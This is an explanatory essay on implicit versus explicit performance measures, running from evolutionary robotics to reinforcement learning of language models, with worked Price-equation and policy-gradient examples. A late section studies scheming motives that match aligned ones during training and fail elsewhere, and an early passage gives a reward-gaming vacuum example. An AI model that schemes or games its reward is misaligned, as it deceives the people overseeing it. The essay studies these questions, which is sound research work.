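# Implicit performance measures in training: what a selection process rewards and what it leaves unspecified about behaviour

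## Scoring what is achieved and scoring how it is done

Many machine-learning systems are trained by letting a program attempt a task, scoring the result, and changing the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The score is called the *performance measure*. An *implicit performance measure* scores the result of the task and puts few or no constraints on how the learner reaches it. An *explicit performance measure* has several terms, which reward particular behaviours or intermediate steps chosen by the designer. The distinction comes from evolutionary robotics, which develops control programs for robots through a process modelled on natural selection. It applies just as well to language models that are rewarded for correct answers.

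Floreano and Urzelai's *Evolutionary Robots with On-line Self-Organization and Behavioral Fitness* (2000) describes an unusually clear case of an implicit measure. A two-wheeled Khepera robot, about 55 mm across, stands in a rectangular arena. At one end, a lamp hangs over a grey patch of floor. At the other end is a black patch, marked by a black stripe on the wall. The lamp is off at the start and comes on when the robot drives over the black patch. The robot's controller receives readings of nearby objects, ambient light and the brightness of the walls, but not the colour of the floor. A sensor under the robot reads the floor colour and sends the reading only to the host computer, which controls the lamp and keeps the score.

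Each controller gets 500 control cycles of 100 milliseconds, 50 seconds in all, from a random starting position. Its score is

$$F = \frac{\text{cycles spent on the grey area while the light is on}}{500}$$

No robot can score 1, since driving to the switch and then to the lamp uses cycles, and a robot that never completes the sequence scores 0. Floreano and Urzelai deliberately left out any term for finding the switch, avoiding walls, driving straight or approaching the light. Evolution still produced controllers that drive to the switch, move to the lamp and stay there, with best scores of about 0.6.

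The robot's behaviour affects this score only through the result. A robot wedged against a wall scores nothing. A robot that arrives a second sooner gains ten cycles under the lamp, so speed raises the score although no term rewards it. The measure leaves open the route, the style of turning, and the internal processing that produces both, insofar as they don't affect time on the grey patch.

### Candidates, policies and rewards

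A learner's *policy* is the rule it uses to turn observations into actions. The light-switching robot's policy is a small neural network, a web of simple units whose connections convert sensor readings into wheel speeds. A *candidate* is one version of the thing being trained, here one controller.

Doncieux and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary robotics*, describe how an *evolutionary algorithm* works. A computer generates a first batch of candidates, usually at random, each encoded as a string of symbols. It translates each string into a controller or a robot body, lets the robot interact with its environment for a while, and computes a score, which the field calls *fitness*, from what the robot did. High scorers become parents, and random mutation and recombination of their strings produce the next generation. The cycle repeats until the candidates pass some threshold or the budget of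 evaluations runs out. Floreano and Urzelai used a population of 100. The 20 best each left five copies, and each bit in a copy had a 5% chance of mutating.

*Reinforcement learning* uses the same kind of number under the name *reward*. It usually keeps a single policy and adjusts it as experience comes in. At each step the learner observes a state $s$ and takes an action $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid s)$, where $\pi$ is the policy; the environment then supplies a reward and a new state. Training aims at the policy with the highest expected total,

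$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $T$ is the last step. (Many versions count later rewards for less.) The reward may come long after the actions that earned it. A chess program may get its only point at the end of the game, and the algorithm must then spread the credit over forty moves. The learner also has to try actions it has no experience of, because the reward carries no information about what would have worked better. Gureckis Lab's *intro to rl* compares this to a school grade: a pupil who sees only the grade learns how well the exam went, but not how to answer any of the questions. In supervised learning the learner gets the correct answer to each example.

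Evolution and reinforcement learning work quite differently, but the same terms can describe what a score contains in both. Nolfi (2022) does this in *Progress and challenges in adaptive robotics*, where "a reward or fitness function" rates the robot in either case.

Developers now often train language models with *reinforcement learning on checkable answers*. The model writes, for example, a piece of code or a solution to a mathematics problem. A program runs the code against tests, or compares the final answer with the known one, and returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. The state is the text so far, each action adds a fragment to it, and the policy is the model. The text leading to the answer corresponds to the robot's route across the arena.

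*Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's artificial intelligence textbook, uses "performance measure" as a general term for whatever evaluates a sequence of environment states. In the chapter's example, a vacuum cleaner scored on the amount of dirt it picks up in an eight-hour shift can do best by repeatedly cleaning the floor and dumping the dirt back. A better measure awards a point for each clean square at each time step. Russell and Norvig conclude that designers should score what they want in the environment, not how they think the agent should behave. This advice generally favours implicit measures, but it doesn't guarantee a good one, since the amount of dirt collected is also a kind of result, though not the one the householder wanted.

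### Three dimensions of a score

Floreano and Urzelai place performance measures in what they call fitness space, which has three dimensions.

The functional–behavioural dimension distinguishes measures that score the causes of behaviour from measures that score its effects. One functional measure comes from an early walking robot, whose designers scored the frequency and amplitude of the oscillations inside its controller. To do this, they had to know beforehand which oscillations make a robot walk. A behavioural measure for the same robot would be the distance it covers. If a wheel on a wheeled robot wears down and the robot begins to drift sideways, a purely functional score stays the same. A distance score would register the fault, and evolution could work around it. However, a walking robot scored on distance might turn out to crawl instead of walk.

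The external–internal dimension concerns whether the robot can take the measurement itself. An exact distance to an obstacle is external, because the robot needs an outside observer or device to obtain it. Battery level and the state of the robot's own sensors are internal. The light-switching score was internal on the Khepera, which carried every sensor the score required. When Floreano and Urzelai set the same task for a larger robot, they relied on a laser positioning system, which moved the score towards the external end without changing what it rewarded. An internal score need not depend on the robot's opinion of its own success, and the Khepera's controller never received the floor reading that earned its points. *Intelligent Agents* warns against defining success by the agent's opinion of itself, because an agent could then achieve a perfect score by deluding itself.

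The explicit–implicit dimension measures how many constraints a person imposes on selection. Floreano and Urzelai use the number of components in the performance measure as a rough indicator, with more components making it more explicit. They place conventional engineering optimisation at one corner of the space (functional, external, explicit) and the self-organisation of autonomous systems at the opposite corner (behavioural, internal, implicit). They favour the latter because they want evolved robots to be able to surprise people, and they think a robot seldom can if a designer has steered it with many terms. Someone who needs a robot to do one particular thing safely may well prefer more predictable behaviour.

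They illustrate the scheme with two imaginary measures for a legged robot that is to learn to walk:

$$f_1 = 2a + b \cdot d \qquad\qquad f_2 = c + d$$

Here $a$ is the oscillation frequency of the leg controller (functional, internal), $b$ is the distance covered (behavioural, external), $c$ is the state of the motors (behavioural, internal), and $d$ is the state of a bump sensor under the belly (behavioural, internal). The value of $d$ is high when the belly is clear of the floor.

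Suppose each quantity runs from 0 to 1, with $a = 1$ when the legs oscillate exactly as prescribed. Under $f_1$, a robot that marches perfectly on the spot scores $2 \times 1 + 0 \times 1 = 2$, while a robot that crosses the whole room with its belly up, using a gait the designer never thought of, scores $2 \times 0 + 1 \times 1 = 1$. The factor of 2 makes the prescribed gait worth more than covering distance. Because the second term is the product $b \cdot d$, distance adds nothing to the score if the robot drags itself along the floor. Under $f_2$, a robot that runs its motors at full current and keeps its belly up scores $1 + 1 = 2$ wherever it ends up. Floreano and Urzelai concede that such robots may "dance without covering much forward distance".

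They judge $f_1$ to be less behavioural, less internal and less implicit than $f_2$. They expect $f_1$ to yield efficient, specific gaits but to require more generations, a larger population and extra equipment to measure distance. They expect $f_2$ to transfer more easily to robots whose mechanics nobody has worked out.

The comparison shows a weakness in counting components. A walking robot is supposed to get somewhere, but $f_2$, supposedly the more implicit of the two, has no term for that. The label on $c$ is also debatable. Silva, Correia and Christensen (2016), in *Evolutionary Robotics*, restate the three dimensions and give the rotational speed of a wheel as an example of something *functional*, and by that standard motor current would be functional too. They also describe the explicit–implicit dimension as the quantity "and nature" of the constraints, which fixes much of the problem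 with counting, because what a term rewards matters more than how many terms there are.

### Seven classes, ordered by what the designer already knew

In *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics*, Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis (2008) survey experiments, mostly with real robots, and classify the performance measures by how much prior knowledge of the solution the designer put into them. They reason that the less the designer supplies, the more of the final behaviour the system must have learned.

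Performance measures are built from two kinds of term. An *outcome term* (called "aggregate" in the survey) scores what the robot accomplished, by whatever means. A *behaviour term* scores how the robot acts, such as whether it turns when its front sensors detect something close. Nelson and colleagues point out that a robot scored this way is learning to turn when its front sensors fire, rather than to avoid objects as such.

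| Class | Prior knowledge in the score | What earns a high score | Example from the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Very high | Matching known correct outputs | Copying recordings of a human operator |
| Behavioural | High | Conduct the designer expects to work | Fast, straight driving with quiet proximity sensors |
| Functional incremental | Moderate to high | A simple ability, then harder ones as the score changes | Walking first, then distance walked before a collision |
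| Tailored | Moderate | Outcome terms, often mixed with behaviour terms | Reaching a light, plus time spent facing it |
| Environmental incremental | Moderate | One fixed score in ever harder surroundings | Peg collection from three successively harder starts |
| Competitive | Very low to moderate | Doing better than other evolving robots | Predator and prey, scored by time until contact |
| Aggregate | Very low | Completing the task | Objects in the nest at the end of the trial |

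The last row is their foraging example, in which a robot must find objects, pick them up and deposit them at a "nest". An aggregate measure counts only the objects at the nest when the trial ends. It gives no information about how the robot searches, grips objects or finds its way back. The count is also zero for almost every random controller, so evolution may have nothing to start from.

Two experiments in the survey scored nearly the same task in very different ways. In Stefano Nolfi's 1997 experiment, a robot with a gripper had to clear pegs out of an arena. Nelson and colleagues judged the scoring procedure so elaborate that only one overall solution could evolve, in which the robot wanders until it finds a peg, grips it, drives to the edge and lets go. This worked in over 90% of attempts, both in simulation and on the real robot. In 2000, Nakamura scored an almost identical simulated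 task by the time left when the robot finished, $F = t_{\max} - t_{\text{finish}}$. Nakamura made the task easier at first by starting robots with the peg already in the gripper, then placed the peg directly in front of them, and finally put it at a random place in the arena. The score has a single outcome term, but the survey rates this class "moderate" because the sequence of starting positions reflects a person's idea of how the task breaks down.

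An example from the same survey shows that counting a score's terms is an unreliable way to judge how much knowledge is built into it. Ziegler and Banzhaf evolved robots to drive about and avoid obstacles using a score with one term, $|v_l - v_r|$, the difference between left and right wheel speeds, which evolution had to minimise. This score rewards turning both wheels alike and never measures whether the robot hits anything, so Nelson and colleagues class it as behavioural, the row of the table with the second most built-in knowledge.

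The survey classes the light-switching score as tailored, though it notes that the score put only limited prior knowledge into the solutions. This looks like a close call, because the score has no behaviour term and the survey elsewhere counts a single achieved quantity, such as the distance a robot pushes a ball, as aggregate. The boundaries between neighbouring classes are not sharp, and the order of the classes is more useful than their labels.

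### Words that change meaning between papers

"Behavioural" means nearly opposite things in the two schemes. Floreano and Urzelai use it for measures that score the effects of behaviour without specifying the mechanism that produces it, while Nelson and colleagues use it for measures that score how the behaviour is carried out, against the designer's idea of a solution. Distance covered, for example, is purely behavioural in the 2000 paper and aggregate in the survey.

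This clash reverses the ranking of the two measures in the walking-robot example. By the survey's definitions, $f_2$, which rewards busy motors and a raised belly, consists entirely of behaviour terms and so belongs in the "high" row. The other measure, $f_1$, combines prescribed oscillation with an outcome term, distance covered, which puts it in the "tailored" row, where less prior knowledge is involved. Floreano and Urzelai rank $f_2$ as the more implicit measure, but the survey's definitions make it the more prescriptive one. Describing measures by their outcome terms and behaviour terms avoids this confusion.

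Wales, Wells and Meeden, in *Nature versus Nurture in Evolutionary Computation*, offer a third scale and use terms more as the survey does. They scored one task, driving a simulated Khepera robot through a labyrinth, at three levels. The sensory-state score rewarded equal infrared readings on the left and right, along with speed and straightness, and deducted points for collisions. The behavioural-expression score dropped the demand for equal readings and kept the rest. The task-achievement score was the share of the floor that the robot covered. They measured this by dividing the floor into cells half as wide as the robot. Many robots weaved from side to side down the corridors, which touches more cells than driving straight, so the way the outcome was measured affected which behaviour was rewarded.

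In artificial life, the study of simulated ecosystems, "implicit" can have the stronger sense that no stated score exists. Floreano and Urzelai mention artificial organisms that are not ranked and reproduce only if their energy reaches a threshold. Nelson and colleagues are sceptical of many such set-ups because gathering "energy icons" is in practice an objective function that a designer chose. In a real test of survival, a robot would drop out when it physically broke. They calculate that 50 robots over 100 generations, with half failing each time, would mean 2,500 broken robots. The light-switching score is implicit in a weaker sense, since a person wrote a formula for it but the formula covers only the result.

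A performance measure can also be implicit in the sense that nothing inside the trained system represents it, even if it is fully explicit in the designer's code. *Russell Norvig Chapter 02*, a set of reading notes on the textbook chapter, states that a machine may or may not explicitly represent its own performance measure.

### Demonstrations, reward models and right answers

The current methods for training language models fit on the survey's scale, some more comfortably than others.

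Demonstrations go at the top. Nelson and colleagues put controllers that copy a human operator in the training-data class. A language model that learns from worked solutions written by people is in the same position, because it is trained to reproduce every line of the solution, including the method.

A learned reward model is harder to place. People compare pairs of outputs, a second network learns to predict which output they prefer, and that prediction becomes the reward. The reward is a single number, so it is very implicit if judged by its count of components. But people's preferences can depend on tone, length and layout as well as on whether the answer is right, so the number combines conduct and result in proportions that nobody specified. The closest method in the survey is "breeder" or "clicker" training, in which a person watches the robot and supplies the feedback directly. Nelson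 and colleagues note that such a trainer needs no formula but still relies on his or her own knowledge of how to do the task. Most reward models probably belong with the tailored measures or somewhat above them. A model whose raters judge only a finished product, without seeing how it was made, would sit lower.

A right-or-wrong reward for the final answer is an aggregate measure. The answer key specifies the correct answer but not how to reach it. When the whole output is a single word, the key amounts to a training label, and the two ends of the scale are nearly the same. They differ when the model writes pages of working before its answer and the reward depends on none of it. Developers can add a bonus for the required format or a penalty for length, and either of these behaviour terms makes the measure a tailored one. The starting point also differs from the robot's. The first light-switching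 controllers were random strings, whereas a language model usually reaches this stage after long training on human text, so human ways of solving problems are already common among the things it is likely to try.

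## How variation and retention turn a score into behaviour

A score only rates behaviour that already exists, so a training process also needs a source of varied candidates and a rule that keeps or strengthens them according to their scores. This loop is called *variation and retention*. The psychologist Donald Campbell gave the idea its best-known name, "blind variation and selective retention", in a 1960 paper on creative thought. "Blind" means that the candidates are produced without any information about which ones will succeed.

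*Without Miracles* quotes Campbell calling the loop "fundamental to all inductive achievements, to all genuine increases in knowledge", but concedes that some versions of this claim may be true by definition. Bickhard and Campbell's *Variations in Variation and Selection* recommends the explanation beyond biology, for anything that fits its surroundings. Such broad claims are loose, but this does little harm if one specifies, for each training method, what varies, what gets a score and what survives.

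### One generation and one training step

In the light-switching experiment, the 100 controllers are encoded as strings of bits, which vary. The robots' runs are scored, and the 20 strings with the best scores are copied five times each, with a few random mutations, while the other 80 are discarded. The score affects only the ranking, so the controller in 20th place leaves as many copies as the one in first.

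*Policy-gradient training*, a common kind of reinforcement learning for language models, works quite differently. In one step, the model might receive a mathematics problem and write 16 answers to it. The answers differ because the model picks each fragment of text at random, according to the probabilities its network computes. A program scores each correct answer 1 and each wrong answer 0. If four are correct, the average score is 0.25, and subtracting it leaves +0.75 for each correct answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. This difference from the average is called the answer's *advantage*. The algorithm then calculates how a small change in each of the network's weights would alter the probability of each answer, and shifts the weights to make answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

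Here the answers vary and are scored, but the training step keeps none of them. It only slightly shifts the weights of a single policy. One can still treat the policy as a population of possible answers, in which a trait's frequency is the share of answers that show it. If all 16 answers are correct, every advantage is zero and the weights do not change.

### The Price equation

George Price, working in London around 1970, found an equation that splits any change in the average of a trait into two parts. Let $z_i$ be the value of the trait in candidate $i$, let $w_i$ be the number of copies that candidate leaves, and let a bar mark an average over the population. Then

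$$\Delta\bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

where $\Delta z_i$ is the average difference between candidate $i$ and its copies. The derivation is short. If candidate $i$ makes up a share $q_i$ of the old population, its copies make up a share $q_i w_i/\bar w$ of the new one, so

$$\Delta\bar z = \sum_i q_i\frac{w_i}{\bar w}\,(z_i+\Delta z_i) - \sum_i q_i z_i$$

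Collecting the terms without $\Delta z_i$ gives the covariance, and the rest is the second term.

The covariance measures whether candidates with more of the trait leave more copies. In an example with invented figures but the real copying rule, 40 of the 100 robot controllers turn left when they meet a wall, and 10 of these are among the best 20. If $z$ is 1 for left-turners and 0 for the rest, and $w$ is 5 for the best 20 and 0 for the others, then $\bar w$ is 1 and the covariance is $(10\times5)/100 - 0.4 = 0.1$. Left-turners therefore rise from 40% to 50% of the population.

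The second term covers changes that happen during copying. Suppose a single bit decides the direction of turning, and mutation flips it in 5% of copies. If 90% of the copies would turn left without mutation, 4.5% of all copies switch from left to right and 0.5% switch from right to left, which leaves 86% turning left. Mutation always pulls this trait towards 50%, its frequency among random strings. That pull comes from the encoding and would be the same under any score.

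The equation can't be false, because it is a rearranged definition of the change in an average. For the same reason, it doesn't predict the next generation's covariance from this one's. To find that covariance, one has to measure it again or have a theory of where it comes from.

### Drift and hitchhiking

Left-turners might have taken 10 of the top 20 places because turning left saves time in that arena. If so, selection directly favours left turns, even though the score has no term for them.

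Left-turners might also have been retained because most of them descend from one controller that was good at finding the switch, and they inherited both habits in the same string. Selection for finding the switch then makes left turns more common as well, an effect biologists call *hitchhiking*. It lasts until the two traits are separated, which tends to happen through mutation and, in algorithms that mix the strings of two parents, through recombination.

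A rise from 40% to 50% in one generation could also be luck. If turning left is unrelated to the score, the expected number of left-turners in the top 20 is eight, since they are 40% of the population. But that number would vary with a standard deviation of about two, so ten would not be unusual. Over many generations, such chance changes add up to *drift*. Without mutation, drift eventually removes one of two equally good variants, and each variant's chance of taking over equals its current share of the population.

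The Price equation alone can't separate these explanations. A trait with no link to the score has an expected covariance of zero, but the covariance in any one generation also reflects chance. To tell direct selection from hitchhiking, an experimenter would have to change only the turning direction and run the robot again. For language models, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common in training.

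### Frank's argument that learning obeys the same equation

An equation about offspring might seem to have little to do with a language model, which has none. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law*, argues that learning algorithms and natural selection share the structure

$$\Delta\theta = \mathbf{M}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\xi}$$

In this equation, $\theta$ is the list of parameters that change, which can be the average traits of a population or the weights of one network. The force $\mathbf{f}$ is typically the slope of performance with respect to each parameter. The metric $\mathbf{M}$ rescales that force, so the same slope can move the parameters a lot in one direction and only a little in another. The bias $\mathbf{b}$ includes influences such as momentum, which keeps parameters moving in the direction they were already going, and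 $\boldsymbol{\xi}$ is noise that averages to zero.

Frank derives this law from the Price equation by fitting a straight line to fitness plotted against a trait. The covariance of fitness and the trait equals the slope of the line times the variance of the trait, so the first term of the Price equation is already a force (the slope) multiplied by a metric (the variance). With many traits, the metric is the table of their variances and covariances. If every animal in a population has the same leg length, the variance is zero, and selection can't change leg length however useful longer legs would be.

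As the population shrinks towards a single point, the slope of the fitted line becomes the gradient at that point, which a neural network's training algorithm calculates. There is no longer a spread of individuals to supply the metric, so the algorithm has to get it elsewhere. Plain gradient descent treats all directions alike, while Adam, a popular refinement, uses earlier gradients to set a separate scale for each parameter.

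Frank shows that the same law describes both evolution and gradient training. That doesn't mean the two would find the same behaviour, and Frank calls the law a mathematical structure, "not an empirical hypothesis". Anything that could make them diverge is in the law's terms. The choice of metric matters a lot for a trait that the score ignores, as even a policy with three actions shows.

### Two equally good actions

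Let the policy choose among a few actions, where an action can stand for a whole way of doing the task. It holds a number $\theta_i$ for each action, its preference (or *logit*), and turns preferences into probabilities with the *softmax* function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j}}$$

Training raises the average reward $\bar r = \sum_j p_j r_j$ by moving each preference in proportion to its effect on that average. Raising $\theta_i$ makes action $i$ likelier and all the others less likely. In symbols, the derivative of $p_j$ with respect to $\theta_i$ is $p_i(1-p_i)$ when $j=i$ and $-p_ip_j$ otherwise. Putting these into the average gives

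$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial \theta_i} = p_i r_i - p_i\sum_j p_j r_j = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

The preference for each action therefore changes by the action's advantage times its probability. Two actions with the same reward have the same advantage, but the preference for the more probable one changes more.

In 2026, Geodesic, a research group that studies how a language model's state before reinforcement learning affects what it learns, built toy models on this formula. In a similar example, actions A and B both earn 1, action C earns 0, and the starting probabilities are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, so the average reward is 0.5. The table shows the result of one step of size 1, along with the result of a different rule, replicator dynamics.

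| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Starting probability | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.500 |
| Policy gradient: change in preference | +0.15 | +0.10 | −0.25 |
| Policy gradient: new probability | 0.363 | 0.230 | 0.406 |
| Replicator dynamics: change in preference | +0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Replicator dynamics: new probability | 0.439 | 0.292 | 0.269 |

Under policy gradient, A starts 1.5 times as likely as B and ends the step $1.5\times e^{0.05}\approx1.58$ times as likely. Nothing in the reward favours A. With many small steps the ratio keeps growing, and by the time C is down to 1%, A has about 82% and B about 17%. Geodesic calls this a rich-get-richer dynamic and proves that, with exact gradients and continuous time, the ratio of two equally good best actions always increases if one starts ahead and some worse action exists. (If the rewards differ, a head start can delay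 the better-paid action but not stop it for ever.)

The growth slows once C is rare. The average reward is then close to 1 and both advantages are close to zero, so the updates are small, even though they are still divided unequally.

### Replicator dynamics and the missing factor

Replicator dynamics come from evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through a population. The share of each strategy grows in proportion to its current share and its advantage:

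$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

The right-hand side is the same expression as before, but here it gives the change in the *probability*, whereas in policy gradient it gives the change in the preference. In terms of preferences, the replicator rule adds $r_i-\bar r$, without the factor $p_i$. A and B therefore get equal additions, and the ratio of their probabilities stays at 1.5 throughout training. When C has nearly gone, A has about 60% and B about 40%. The evolutionary algorithm for the light-switching robots behaves much like this on average, since two equally good controllers have the same expected number of copies.

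In Frank's terms, the two rules apply the same force through different metrics. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) traced the difference to the extra probability factor and showed that this factor makes policy gradient slow to adapt. The test was matching pennies, a game in which one player wins by showing the same side of a coin as the other. The opponent showed heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest, and the paper measured how far each learner fell short of the best fixed choice. For policy gradient, the shortfall grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. With a third action added that forfeits the round, it grew in proportion to the number of rounds. For Hedge, an algorithm closely related to replicator dynamics, the shortfall stayed constant. By the time tails starts to win, policy gradient has made tails rare, and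 it strengthens rare actions slowly.

If a training run has already made one of two good methods rare, correcting this later by changing the reward to favour the rare method will work slowly at first.

Learners usually have to work from samples. To get the replicator update right on average, an algorithm has to divide by the probability of the action it sampled, so an action with probability 0.01 gets a weight of 100 when it is sampled. In policy gradient, this division cancels the extra factor of the action's probability. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics*, point out that sampled replicator updates are noisier because of these large weights. With samples, the replicator rule no longer holds the ratio of A to B fixed in any single run.

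### Chance in the first few samples

Sampled policy gradient replaces the probability $p_i$ with the fraction of samples in which the action appeared, and the true average reward with the group's average. Suppose a group of four contains no A, two Bs and two Cs. B's preference rises by $\tfrac{2}{4}(1-0.5)=0.25$, C's falls by the same amount, and A's doesn't change. The ratio of A's probability to B's drops from 1.5 to about 1.17. A second draw like this would make B more likely than A, and the rich-get-richer effect would then favour B.

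This could plausibly happen by chance, since with the starting probabilities above, nearly 18% of groups of four contain at least one B and one C but no A. Geodesic simulated repeated runs that all began with A and B exactly equal. With small groups and a high learning rate, the runs ended at very different mixtures of the two actions. With larger groups and a lower learning rate, they ended at more similar mixtures because the updates stayed closer to the exact gradient.

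An evolutionary algorithm keeps resampling the population even when every candidate scores the same, so a neutral trait can keep drifting. But in the policy-gradient version here, every advantage is zero in a group made up entirely of As and Bs, so the group causes no change. The unscored trait moves only while the model still sometimes fails, so most of the movement comes early in training.

*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) gives some idea of how much real training runs can diverge. Zhong trained a small chat model, Qwen3.5-2B, 60 times on the same prompts in the same order. After each answer, the model had to give itself a reward from 0 to 9, with no criteria. All 60 runs ended up somewhat different. Some models claimed human-like feelings, some produced hyphenated word salad, and some took on new identities, such as the Guardian Angel of China. Half of the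 runs used one wording of the request for a reward and half used another, but runs with the same wording also differed. Zhong calls the work mostly a toy project, and it is weak evidence about neutral traits because the model set its own reward. An early accident could change the later scoring as well as the behaviour, which would probably exaggerate the spread.

### How the policy divides up its choices

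The rich-get-richer result depends on how the policy is parameterised as well as on the algorithm. In the toy model, A, B and C each have their own preference, in one flat list. Suppose instead that one parameter sets the probability that the policy attempts the task (initially 0.5), and a separate parameter sets the probabilities of A and B when it does (initially 0.6 and 0.4). The starting probabilities of the three actions are again 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. Because A and B earn the same reward, changing the second parameter has no effect on the average reward. Its exact gradient is therefore zero, and the same policy-gradient algorithm keeps the ratio of A to B at 1.5, apart from sampling noise.

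A language model probably falls somewhere between the two arrangements. It picks text one fragment at a time, which resembles a sequence of separate choices, but the choices share weights, so strengthening one disturbs others. Hitchhiking in a network works through these shared weights, because weights that help produce correct answers may also help produce a certain tone or style of reasoning. Geodesic lists the dependence on the softmax arrangement as an open question, and it is a serious one because a modest change in the arrangement removes the effect.

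### Thought processes that act alike in training

The actions in the toy model can just as well stand for ways of thinking. A coding model might complete a task because it intends to help the user, or because it intends to earn a high reward, and the tests pass either way. Geodesic models this with several patterns of cognition, each of which produces actions with its own probabilities. If pattern $c$ takes action $a$ with probability $P(a\mid c)$, its effective reward is

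$$R_c = \sum_a P(a\mid c)\, r_a$$

The preference for each pattern then changes by $p_c(R_c-\bar R)$, which is the earlier formula with patterns in place of actions.

Geodesic's simulation has an ineffective pattern that tends to fail, an aligned pattern that tends to succeed everywhere, and a misaligned pattern that matches the aligned one in training but not in new situations. Three runs with different starting shares of the aligned and misaligned patterns looked the same throughout training. In new situations, only the run that started with more of the aligned pattern did well.

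The three-action example shows how large the gap can get. Suppose the aligned pattern starts with a share of 0.3 and the misaligned one with 0.2, and both always succeed in training, but the misaligned one always fails in new situations. When failures in training are down to 1%, the model succeeds in about 82% of new situations. If the two starting shares are swapped, it succeeds in about 17%. Both runs receive the same reward at every step, so nobody could tell them apart from the score.

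This argument holds only if the two patterns earn exactly the same reward, and different motives may seldom do so. Geodesic raises the possibility that schemers, which only pretend to share the task's aim, do slightly worse in training because they sometimes defect. The honest motive could then become more common even if it started out rare. But a schemer that never defected during training would not have this disadvantage.

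It is also unclear whether a real network has separate motives with definite shares, since several could contribute to the same action. Geodesic presents its models as aids to intuition, not proof of what happens in language models. In the closest experiment, which used models built for the purpose, Barzdukas and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy rose on the rewarded questions but fell to 0% on a second set with identical content (*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*).

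### Where the variation is not blind

Campbell's picture fits the evolved robots well. Mutation flips bits without regard to what they do, so improvement depends on lucky flips. Policy-gradient training instead calculates, for all the weights at once, which way to move each one to make a successful answer more likely.

Policy-gradient training doesn't need trial and error to work out how to change the network, but it still needs it to find out what works, because it can learn only from answers the model has produced. If a method has a probability of 1 in 10,000, it appears in about one in every 625 groups of 16 answers, and until then the reward can't strengthen it directly. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that exploration also determines which motives the reward ever evaluates.

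A pretrained model's trials are far from random. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, describes an idea by its initial probability, its final usefulness, and how much the thinker knew about that usefulness beforehand. The first generation of an evolved robot is produced without any such prior knowledge. A language model trained on thousands of worked solutions gives high probability to methods that have worked for people, so its trials are not completely blind.

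In defence of Campbell, *The Principle of Blind Variation* argues that informed guesses rest on knowledge gained from earlier trial and error, so the variation was blind at that earlier stage. For a language model, the earlier trial and error could be that of the people who wrote the text. This may well rescue Campbell's general claim, but it does little to help forecast a particular training run. The formula $p_i(r_i-\bar r)$ contains the probabilities at the moment of training, whatever their history, and a pretrained model starts with very uneven ones. Two methods that earn the same reward can start with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.0003, and the rarer one may never appear often enough for its reward to make a difference.

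## Why the solution that is kept is often a simple one

When a robot controller starts as a random string, the encoding determines how many strings produce each behaviour, and therefore how likely each solution is at the start. People often say that selection then finds the simplest effective solution. This claim is testable, but "simple" has at least five meanings, and they don't always identify the same solution as the simplest.

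| Sense of "simple" | What to count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Short description | Length of the shortest statement of the behaviour | "Keep the wall on your right" |
| Few exact settings | Parameters that must have particular values | A controller that works with most of its weights set at random |
| Few inputs | Observations that affect the action | A robot that steers by one of its eight sensors |
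| Short computation | Processing steps before the action | Looking up an answer in a table |
| Small change | Distance from the starting policy | Running, for a robot that already walks |

A solution that is short to write down may still be slow to run or hard to reach from what a system already does. A program for the millionth digit of π is short but takes much longer to run than looking up an answer in a multiplication table, which takes one step but requires a long list. For a robot that already maps its surroundings, switching to "keep the wall on your right" could be a large change, even though the rule is short.

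### Counting strings

Suppose an encoding has 20 bits, which gives $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 possible strings. One solution needs only five particular bits to have the right values, so $2^{15}$ = 32,768 strings encode it, or 1/32 of the total. Another solution scores equally well but needs 12 particular bits to have the right values, so only $2^8$ = 256 strings encode it, or 1/4,096. Random search therefore finds the five-bit solution 128 times as often. If no string encodes both and the search stops at its first success, it will stop at the five-bit solution 128 times out of 129.

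Regardless of how the strings are scored, a population of 100 random strings, the size used for the light-switching robots, has about a 96% chance of containing the five-bit solution and about a 2.4% chance of containing the 12-bit one.

Mutation gives the five-bit solution another advantage. If each bit has a 5% chance of flipping, as it did for those robots, a copy of the five-bit solution stays intact 77% of the time ($0.95^5$), and a copy of the 12-bit solution 54% of the time ($0.95^{12}$). The 12-bit solution would need about 43% more copies per parent to produce as many intact ones. This loss belongs to the second term of the Price equation, which covers changes during copying.

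The comparison so far is between one simple solution and one complicated one, but complicated solutions usually outnumber simple ones. If there were 1,000 separate 12-bit solutions, together they would fill 24% of the space, while the five-bit solution would fill 3%. Random search would then stop at a complicated solution 89% of the time, though the five-bit solution would still be by far the most likely single outcome. The kind of solution that random search is likely to find therefore depends on whether the number of solutions grows faster with complexity than each one's share of the space shrinks.

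Counting also assumes that the search is blind. If a complicated solution earns partial credit for each correct bit, evolution can build it one bit at a time and may reach it before finding a simple solution that earns nothing until all five bits are right.

### From exact settings to short descriptions

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, explain its connection to probability with monkeys at typewriters. If each typewriter has $M$ keys, a monkey types a particular string of 1,000 digits with probability $1/M^{1000}$. But if the string is 01 repeated 500 times, a 21-character program can print it, and a monkey typing into a computer produces that program with probability $1/M^{21}$.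 Outputs with short programs are therefore much more likely when the random typing is run as a program.

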